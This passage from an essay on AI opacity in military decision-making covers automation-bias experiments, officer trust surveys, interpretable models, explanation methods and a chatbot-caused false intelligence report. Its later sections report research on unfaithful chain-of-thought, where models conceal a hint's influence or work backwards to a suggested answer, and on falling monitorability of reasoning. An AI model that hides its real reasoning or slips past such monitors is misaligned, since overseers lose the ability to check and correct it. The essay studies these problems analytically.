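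Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most prone to automation bias. But their curve includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so a peak in reliance isn't necessarily a peak in error. The fall in reliance among people with the most knowledge of AI also rests on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The study also measured people's existing background and didn't train anyone, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern.

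Another of their results comes closer to measuring skill. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with the least background in AI were right only about half the time when they made a change on an algorithm's advice, while those with the most were right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of these trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

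Both figures look low partly because the total includes trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of civilians would follow it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it hadn't. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. A commander needs to pay the same attention to testing to make use of a warning about nets.

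It isn't clear that training in AI caused the difference. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, but it also teaches them warfighting and how to make decisions under pressure. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the civilians. Their scores for background in AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training was the cause.

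Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't help them accept good advice. They rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 per cent. Some may have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it.

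The experiment couldn't show how people behave when software fails to raise an alarm, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In the district, the software misses two launchers, and a commander might route a convoy past one of them because the map shows nothing there.

### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed more experienced officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army adopted a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which differed at random in factors such as precision, human control and civilian deaths. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

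The officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise versions of the technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, for the versions that killed the most civilians. The officers also trusted the technology more under American or international regulation than under none.

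These officers were sensibly cautious, but the survey measured their trust and did not test whether they could interpret a result. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that worked without a human. In machine learning, precision is the share of flags that are right, while accuracy is the share of all cases sorted correctly. The launcher software is 94.9 per cent accurate in the district, so it would almost meet the officer's standard if that meant accuracy, but its precision is only 27 per cent. The officer may have been speaking loosely, but a contract or briefing slide that confused the two terms in the same way could mislead its readers.

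The survey was also small. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes nearly 100 usable responses from a group that doesn't represent the American military. Lushenko's earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), reports that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. If so, a commander's doubts might have no effect on the decision.

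### Two million users

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. About 3 million people can use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). By 9 February it had passed a million users (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and in September a senior official said it had seen more than 2 million in one week (Defense One, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

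Some of the figures in between are hard to reconcile. In June the Pentagon's technology chief said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Later that month the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, said that over 1.6 million people "have used" the portal since it opened. It is unlikely that nearly everyone who had ever tried the portal was using it every day.

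The department has announced numbers of users, prompts and AI agents, but it doesn't seem to have published the number of people it has trained or any test of what they can do. This makes it much harder to find out what users have learned. In February officials said training for all personnel would continue.

In July the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, called training "really the key" to wider use of the portal, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. He wanted introductory instruction to explain how the technology works and make people comfortable with it, after which leaders would show staff how to use it in their daily jobs. This is good advice for getting hesitant people to start using the portal, but teaching them when to stop relying on it would also take something like examples of confident wrong answers.

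The portal is used mainly for administrative work, and an adviser from the software company Workday said at the same event that the Pentagon wasn't putting agents "at the pointy end of the spear". Drafting memos with a chatbot doesn't put anyone in danger, but a soldier who does it gets used to a tool that is usually right, and may come to trust Maven in the same way.

Other research gives some reason to worry about this. Washington Technology describes a January 2026 study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong. In a Princeton study from February, talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its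 users alert.

The United States has in principle accepted a duty to train users. The 2023 declaration on military AI urges states to train people who "use or approve the use of" such systems until they understand the systems' capabilities and limitations well enough to make informed judgments. The words "or approve" seem to cover a commander who authorizes the use of a system but never operates it.

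### Could a short course make things worse?

If people with a little knowledge rely on AI the most, a two-day course might turn a wary commander into an overconfident one. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is the best evidence for this objection, so the problems with the curve weaken the objection. The West Point results suggest the opposite, because the cadets had much stronger backgrounds in AI than the civilians and followed bad advice less often. They were also more sceptical. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

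The objection is a good reason to be careful about what a course contains. A lecture on what AI can do might raise confidence without adding any skill. A commander who works through the 67 flagged vehicles, guesses 60 launchers and finds out that there were 18 learns how far off that guess was. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of overreliance with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Instructors could therefore plant mistakes in the exercises so that trainees get used to finding them, then test trainees on new cases to see whether their judgment has improved or only their confidence.

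For the content of such a course, there is a useful framework in CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), written for commanders by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers three things a commander should consider, and each suggests an exercise with the launcher software:

- **Scope.** Commanders should know what a system is for and whether its boundaries are clear. Trainees could list what the software counts as a launcher and decide whether an empty garage with tyre tracks falls outside its job.
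- **Context shifts.** To check for settings unlike the training data, trainees could compare the district's weather, terrain and nets with the testers' conditions, then rework the figures for a new base rate.
- **Projection and prediction.** Software can project how far a launcher could drive overnight from its speed and the roads. Predicting where its crew will decide to go is much harder, and the two could look the same on a map.

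Lack of time is the main obstacle to training users. *AI on the Frontline*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, warns that faster deployment shortens training and leaves operators with fewer rehearsed scenarios. Courses also go out of date when the software changes, though a lesson on base rates would still apply to a new model.

Training also can't help much if an organisation insists on a poor measure. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, describes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* how the Pentagon used enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, yet in a later study only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. Similarly, if a headquarters judged its officers by how many flagged vehicles they struck, the officers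 might strike them even if they understood the 27 per cent.

### Relying on a trained adviser

Commanders consult meteorologists and military lawyers without training in meteorology or law, and they could likewise leave the statistics to a technical staff officer. That officer could look at the 67 flags and tell the commander that about one in four is a launcher and that the radar can identify which ones. The commander could then make a sound decision without knowing what a base rate is.

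An adviser with technical training can make up for most of a commander's lack of it, and in a large headquarters this is probably better than trying to turn every commander into an analyst. But the adviser has to be available. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's claim that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. A commander won't consult an adviser in those seconds if the adviser is asleep or responsible for three other units. The adviser could do much of the work beforehand, for example by writing a rule that nobody strikes a flagged vehicle in the district without radar confirmation.

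Commanders also have to know when to ask for an explanation. Someone who mistakes a score for a probability won't see anything to ask about, so commanders need a little training of their own, enough to ask what any percentage is a percentage of. They also need to judge the adviser, who can be wrong too. Cadets in the West Point experiment gave no special weight to a person's advice, changing their answers 6.1 per cent of the time for a human analyst and 6.5 per cent for an algorithm.

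The Pentagon already sends specialists to units, though mostly to build tools. MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force works alongside troops to build them, using platforms such as GenAI.mil and Maven. At Fort Campbell in Kentucky, the team made an AI agent for the 101st Airborne Division that cut one cybersecurity job from 100 hours to 15. The team then relied on officers who had learned to use the agent, whom it calls champions, to spread it to other units.

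The hours saved measure speed, and a unit could save 85 hours and still misread the result. But the arrangement would suit advisers well. A specialist who had spent a month with the launcher analysts would know which vehicles the model confused and which figures the briefings left out, which an outside expert on a short visit would probably not learn. The champions could pass this knowledge on along with the tool.

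### Clearer displays

A change to the screen would reach every user at once, including those who missed the course. Instead of "0.91" or "90 per cent accurate", it could display "about 18 of these 67 vehicles are launchers", so the commander would not have to do any arithmetic.

But the software would need an estimate of the base rate, and the staff's figure of 20 launchers might be wrong. If there were 10 launchers in the district, about 15 per cent of the flags would be right, and if there were 40, about 43 per cent would be. The display should therefore give a range instead of a single figure, and name whoever supplied the estimate. The problem is greater between allies. According to Perry World House, NATO officials acknowledge that member states apply different confidence thresholds, so two headquarters might see different lists from the same data. Each screen should therefore show the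 threshold it uses.

Designers could also add explanations of terms. The Army has a chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, that answers questions from a set of approved documents, and a similar tool on the launcher screen could tell a commander what a score means. But it would help only commanders who thought to ask. According to Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can also make the misplaced trust that Wood warned about more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

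The research they cite supports designs that get users to check an output for themselves. The launcher screen could hide each score until the analyst had looked at the picture and recorded a judgment. If the judgment and the score disagreed, a second analyst would review the site. This would slow everyone down, and an analyst with 72 seconds for each site might soon start clicking "launcher" without looking, just to see the score.

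## The complexity of the learned model

Even with a clearance, the company's files and technical training, the commander could not find out why Site 4 scored 0.84 and Site 7 only 0.62. This is Burrell's third form of opacity, in which nobody knows the answer, including the engineers who built the software.

### Readable code and open data

If the company published everything, a reader might start with the training program, which could be only a few hundred lines long. Any competent programmer could follow it, but it contains nothing about launchers, and the same program could train a model to find ships or tumours. The labels on the training images record which ones show a launcher, but not which features identify it. Whatever the model has learned about those features is in its weights, millions of numbers that no person chose.

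Burrell traced the difficulty to the interplay of code and data. Each can be clear on its own, and the complexity arises when the code runs on the data. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) argues that such systems are opaque even to their developers because they are highly complex and because people train them instead of programming them. A payroll program may have a million lines that no one person has read, but somebody had a reason for each line and may have left a note about it. Training set the launcher model's weights, so no engineer had a reason for each value.

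*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes opacity of inference from opacity of training. Roughly, inference is how a finished model gets from an input to an output, and training is how the model came to be as it is. The commander's question about Site 4 concerns inference. An engineer might discover that the model responds to long shadows without learning which training photographs caused this.

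### From ten weights to 1,023 terms

Size is only part of the problem, because the way the parts combine matters more. Suppose the software described each site by ten yes-or-no features, such as wheel tracks, a road nearby and a net. The simplest score adds up one weight for each feature that is present:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Each x is 1 if the site has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The ten weights would fit on a card. If tracks have a weight of 0.2, they add 0.2 at every site that has them, and the commander can object that this seems too much for farmland.

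But tracks probably mean more beside a hidden clearing than beside a barn. An engineer can allow for that by adding a term that counts only when both features in a pair are present. Ten features make 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. Each feature is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible terms, excluding the empty group.

| Features | Weights if the score only adds | Terms if every combination counts |
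|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

With all these terms, the tracks no longer count for a single fixed amount. They appear in 512 of the terms, and what they add to a score depends on which of the other nine features are present. Those nine features can occur in 512 combinations, so the tracks could have as many as 512 different effects on the score.

An analyst could still use this book. A site with four features involves only 15 terms, each with a plain meaning such as "tracks and a net together", so the analyst could look them up, add them and notice if one seemed absurd.

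### Units with no assigned meaning

A neural network that reads pictures doesn't start from named features. It starts from the brightness of each point in the image, perhaps 10,000 numbers for a small one. In the plainest kind of network, a unit in the first layer multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on, and if it's negative, the unit passes on zero:

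output = max(0, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀,₀₀₀p₁₀,₀₀₀ + offset)

Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the one before it, until the last layer produces a score. Without the cut-off at zero, all the layers would reduce to one long sum, no more complicated than the ten-weight card. With the cut-off, different units drop out for different pictures, so two photographs that look alike to a person can go through different sums.

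No one assigns a function to the individual units of a neural network. After training, an engineer who collects the images that one unit responds to most strongly might find long shadows, the edges of ponds and a border that one satellite adds to its images. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the same difficulty in language models, where a single neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions. One suggested cause is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

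The book of 1,023 terms had an entry for tracks and a net, but the network has only something like "unit 212 together with unit 680", which means nothing to an officer or an engineer.

### What the vendor doesn't know either

Complexity denies everyone the reasons for an output. It also denies them some of the limits, and this may matter more to the commander.

With the ten-weight card, a reader can work out many limits in advance. None of the ten features involves snow, so snow can affect the score only by hiding one of them, such as the tracks. Nobody can work out a network's limits from its weights this way, so people have to test it. Ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as snow, dusk, nets and smoke, make 1,024 combinations, and testing them all would take 102,400 photographs at 100 each. In practice, testers will cover the combinations that seem likely. Both the vendor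 and the army will have to guess how the model behaves in the rest, and an enemy will look for those untested combinations.

Some methods rest on known assumptions. Lindelauf and Meerveld discuss Gaussian processes, which make statistical guesses from limited data and often assume that small changes in the input lead to small, predictable changes in the result. They warn that military conditions can change abruptly and break that assumption. An officer who knows about the assumption can watch for abrupt changes. The launcher network's manual doesn't include a similar warning, because its makers don't know what the network relies on. Wood's view is that a commander needs to know when a system works, but not why. This makes the testers' job hard, because they have to find out when the network works without knowing its assumptions.

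### Simple models from the start

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should avoid this opacity by using models whose form is restricted so that a person can follow them. The right restriction depends on the subject. For data in tables, it often means using very few factors, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

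Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and needs more than 130 factors. She reports that a list of three if-then rules, which uses only a person's age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well. A computer found the rules by searching the data, though they look simple enough for a person to have written. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries has at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

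Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the performance of the various methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The predictions improved because she could read the results, notice errors in the data and start again. She also objects that no data lay behind a well-known chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain.

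Her evidence comes mostly from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data are already meaningful facts such as an age or a voltage. She accepts that images are harder. Deep networks have brought major gains in image analysis, and it is less clear what a readable image model would be. She still thinks designers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy.

The launcher software does two jobs, and her argument applies better to one of them. Finding a launcher shape in a photograph probably needs a network. Combining that finding with radio intercepts and agents' reports doesn't, because those are a handful of named facts. The army could do the second job with a points card:

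| Evidence | Points available | Site 4 | Site 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model finds a launcher shape | 0 to 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fresh wheel tracks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Military radio traffic nearby | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second source within 48 hours | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The commander can see at once that radio traffic accounts for two points of the three-point difference between the sites. The last point comes from the image model, and nobody knows why it scored one picture higher than the other.

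The card also lets the commander account for information the software lacks. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges must somehow allow for this themselves, and many may not realise they need to. If a liaison officer reports that the radio traffic near Site 4 comes from a friendly unit's repair workshop, the commander can take off two points and get six. With a score of 0.84, nobody would know how much to subtract, or whether the software had counted the radio traffic at all.

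*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule that Rudin proposed for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Nobody could use a black box for such a decision unless they could prove that no interpretable model was about as accurate. According to the paper, this rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box. An army could probably prove this for reading satellite images, at least for now, but it would struggle to prove it for the step that combines the evidence.

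Unlike a readable bail score, a readable military model could help an enemy avoid detection. An enemy that captured the points card would know to keep its radios off and sweep away its tracks. The army would therefore have to classify the card and still make sure that every officer who relied on it could see it.

### Explanations fitted afterwards

If the army keeps the network, engineers can build a second program to explain it. One common method makes several hundred copies of the photograph of Site 4, each with different patches greyed out. The network scores every copy. A simple model then learns to predict those scores from which patches were visible, and the patches with the largest weights become the explanation. Another method produces a saliency map, which colours each part of the picture according to how much it affected the score.

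Rudin's objection is partly logical. An explanation that matched the network in every case would be a readable replacement for it, so any explanation simpler than the network must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the network nine times out of ten, it will be wrong for about one of the twelve sites on the launcher list, and the commander can't tell which.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but be wrong about how the model reached them. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which built a simple model to imitate COMPAS. The imitation used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, so the imitation may have matched its results using different variables.

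The same thing could happen with launchers. Suppose most of the launchers in the training pictures stood beside roads, where there were no trees to hide their shadows, and the network learned to look for the shadows. An explanation program that works from a map could reproduce nearly all of the network's rankings using distance to the nearest road. A commander who believed this explanation would double-check the sites far from roads, but the main danger would be that the network misses launchers on cloudy days, when they cast no shadows.

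Saliency maps avoid that mistake because they work from the picture itself, but they show only which parts of the picture the network uses, not how it uses them. Rudin shows maps for one photograph in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She adds that demonstrations of these methods tend to show only the map for the correct label, which makes the methods look better than they are. An analyst can check for this problem by asking for the "milk tanker" map of Site 4 as well as the "launcher" map, since neither explains the score if the two look alike.

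Despite Rudin's argument, these explanations can still be useful. Scientists learn from models that are false in detail, such as a slope without friction, because they know roughly where the simplification fails and can test it by experiment. If a map highlights the shadow, a tester can photograph launchers at noon and under cloud to check whether the model relies on it. A commander with a minute for each site can't run that test. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, to find faults, and don't show them to the people who use the system. Explanations of the launcher list also seem better suited to testers than to commanders.

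### The model's own written reasoning

The launcher network produces only scores, but the chat assistant on the same screen can write out its reasoning. Many language models now write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can help determine the answer. The chain of thought looks like the explanation the commander wanted.

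Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by altering the reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks tested.

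A newer experiment, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open-weight models built to reason at length. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint suggests the answer that the user seems to want, and others include answers hidden in the formatting or in the question's technical data. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, and Young checked whether the written reasoning in those runs mentioned it.

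The share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for a ByteDance model to 89.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did, which is some reason not to assume that the 2023 finding about larger models always holds. Models mentioned hints about what the user wanted only 53.9 per cent of the time.

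Such hints are common in a headquarters. Suppose a staff officer types that the general is fairly sure Site 2 holds a launcher, and asks the assistant what the reports show. The assistant concludes that the site probably does hold one, and cites the road access and the covered vehicle. If the general's opinion influenced the answer, there is perhaps an even chance that the assistant's explanation would mention it. The officer can check for this influence by deleting the remark and asking again.

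Using a simple keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the long reasoning passages but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An officer whose screen showed the answer but hid the reasoning would miss most of these warnings.

Young's percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because they depend on how one judges whether a passage really acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three automated methods of judging to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on questions without planted hints or errors. Models that reason at length did better in that study but were "still not entirely faithful".

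Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can show a supervisor signs of trouble even if it is not a faithful record. For example, a person or a second program could read the assistant's reasoning and stop the assistant if the text showed it planning to ignore a no-strike zone. AI companies use their models' reasoning in this way, and they call the degree to which it works monitorability.

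Monitoring a model's chain of thought may be becoming a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview also reports a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which found monitorability "significantly lower" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. The finding comes from OpenAI's own tests, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its new product. An army that upgraded its assistant could therefore get better answers that are harder to check.

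### Tracing the computation

Instead of trusting what a model writes, researchers can try to follow what it computes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method has several steps:

1. They train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original. Its 30 million components, called features, often respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a word that rhymes.
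2. For one prompt, they record which features are active and how strongly each one influences the others. They keep a separate entry for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
3. They remove the weak connections and group related features by hand, which leaves a diagram that a person can read.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress one group of features and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

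For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step toward the answer.

They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path in the diagram estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned the explanation by imitating descriptions of how people add in its training text.

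In another test, the researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and told it the answer a person had worked out by hand. The model's written working arrived at that answer, but the diagram showed that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to find an intermediate figure that would lead there. An officer who read only the written working would have seen a calculation that seemed to confirm the person's result. A commander who told the assistant how many launchers to expect might get the same kind of confirmation.

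Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these impressive results are partial. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples because the method worked on them, and even those diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also can't trace why a model attends to particular parts of the prompt, so it couldn't show why the model used the suggested cosine. They say a safety check based on the method would be quite likely to miss a problem, so finding nothing should provide very little reassurance.

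*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, uses another method to read a model's internal state, the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how a pattern of internal activity affects the model's later words, on average, across many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not they end up in the answer. The paper calls these concepts the J-space and compares them to the small part of human brain activity that people can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples of this human activity, including an image that pops into someone's head and a deliberate plan to go shopping.

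A tool like this might one day show that the concept "decoy" was active in the chat assistant while its answer described a launcher. But if the comparison with the brain holds, most of the model's processing lies outside the J-space, just as most of what a brain does is inaccessible to its owner. The tool also depends on a model that produces words, so it wouldn't apply directly to the network that scored Site 4. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the work by two neuroscientists, written after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their queries. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't a substitute for another laboratory repeating the experiments.

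### Humphreys and essential opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in general terms while writing about computer simulations. On his account, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A process is transparent if someone can break it into steps, each acceptable on its own and in combination with the others.

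Suppose the launcher network has 25 million weights and uses each of them once for a picture. A person who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 290 days to work out a single score, and longer for a real image network, which reuses its weights across the picture. The launcher would have moved by then. Even if every multiplication were correct, nobody could judge whether all 25 million together were a sensible way of recognising a launcher.

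A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines opacity in terms of time, as the inability to survey the steps of a process soon enough to help the person responsible for the decision. Checking takes time and effort, which people weigh against the benefit of the result. The post notes that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense, and it allows that some opacity might go deeper.

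A later post, Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), adds that organisations will spread the problem when they redesign their work around language models, because the models displace steps that people could survey. In a headquarters, an analyst might once have written a note on each site, a colleague might have read the notes, and a third officer might then have ranked the sites. Each could have explained afterwards what they had done and why. If one run of the software replaces all three, the ranked list may be just as good, but there is nobody to ask about the steps that produced it.

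It's less obvious that the launcher network is essentially opaque. Humphreys's definition concerns the elements that matter, and most of the 25 million multiplications may not matter. The answer depends on whether a short description of the calculation can be accurate. Two steps captured much of the calculation for the Dallas question. But if Site 4 outscored Site 7 because of 9,000 tiny differences in the texture of the ground, any description short enough for a person to use would leave out most of the reason. Lindsey and colleagues lean towards the more pessimistic view, and found that even fairly simple answers seemed to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe them faithfully.

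### Is complexity only a lack of training?

The success with Dallas suggests an objection to treating complexity as a separate source of opacity. Cardiologists can read heart traces that most people can't. Perhaps learned models are similar, and few people have yet learned to read their weights. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* comments that in a sense these networks "are not opaque at all", and engineers can indeed inspect and alter every number in them. On this view, specialists will learn to read the weights as methods improve, and the answer to complexity will be to train more specialists.

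Tracing supports this view. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a diagram in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within an hour or two. They also say that their software takes some time to learn. Someone without that practice would see a tangle of lines, and by the trained-person test, their difficulty is lack of training.

But that holds for about a quarter of the prompts. For the rest, the same experts had the weights, the best tools available and as much time as they wanted, and didn't find a satisfactory explanation. A commander who doesn't know what a base rate is can learn it in an afternoon from someone who does, but no course can teach them why Site 4 beat Site 7, because nobody knows yet and finding out will take research.

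Whether opacity comes from a lack of training or from the model's complexity can therefore differ from one question to another about the same model, and it can change over time. Before researchers developed these tracing tools, nobody could have drawn the diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition, so the opacity clearly came from complexity. Since March 2025, a person with the right tools and some practice can follow it. The change may also go the other way. These diagrams describe a small model from 2024, and people will have to adapt the methods for each new one. If newer models also write reasoning that is harder to monitor, as OpenAI reports of Astra, specialists may be unable to answer a question about this year's assistant that they could answer about last year's.

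As Humphreys emphasizes, opacity depends on the person and the moment. Suppose the army had specialists who could trace the launcher network as well as Anthropic's team traced its own model. At one to two hours per score, they would need 12 to 24 hours for the twelve sites, and they might succeed with three. The commander would still have to decide without their help. An investigator asking the same question a month after the strike could wait for the answer, so a score that is opaque to the commander might be readable to the investigator.

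The objection is most dangerous when people use it to choose a remedy. If the army mistakes the Site 4 question for a gap in training, it will send officers on longer courses, and they'll come back with the same question and perhaps more confidence in the software. The opposite mistake, blaming the model's complexity when an explanation is available, is probably more common. People can easily say "It's a black box" about any score, including the 0.91 beside Site 1, which the manual explains. Before accepting that answer, a commander could ask whether anyone has managed to answer this kind of question about this kind of model. If so, the army can find that person or learn the method. If not, it can test the software on more pictures like those of Site 4 and Site 7, and send a drone to look at both sites.

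## When several sources act at once, and which remedy comes first

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported a failure that may have involved several sources of opacity at once. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American forces that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

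Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, describes armed troops preparing to board the ship and military aircraft already in the air. Officials looked harder at the intelligence report only just before the operation, and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The military called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

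### From a query to a boarding party

The fullest account of the steps is in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. A manifest lists goods, and many goods have both harmless and military uses. Carbon fibre, for example, goes into fishing rods and into the centrifuges that enrich uranium. (CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.)

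At this step the analyst needed to know the tool's limits, especially how often it gets such identifications wrong. Lack of technical training explains the gap if a trained analyst seeing the same screen would have checked the answer against the manifest. Vendor secrecy explains it if the company had measured the error rate and kept it private. If nobody had measured it, model complexity played a part, because nobody can work out an error rate from the weights. The reporting fits all three explanations, but lack of training requires the fewest assumptions, since anyone can learn in an hour that chatbots sometimes invent things.

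The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and reached its false conclusion. It lacked sourcing to show readers which parts of the conclusion came from intercepts, which from public documents and which from neither. Classification could have kept some readers from seeing the intercepts. But if the chatbot had the right documents and still drew the wrong conclusion, the reasons for its error were missing too, and the model's complexity would keep even an analyst cleared to read every document from seeing them.

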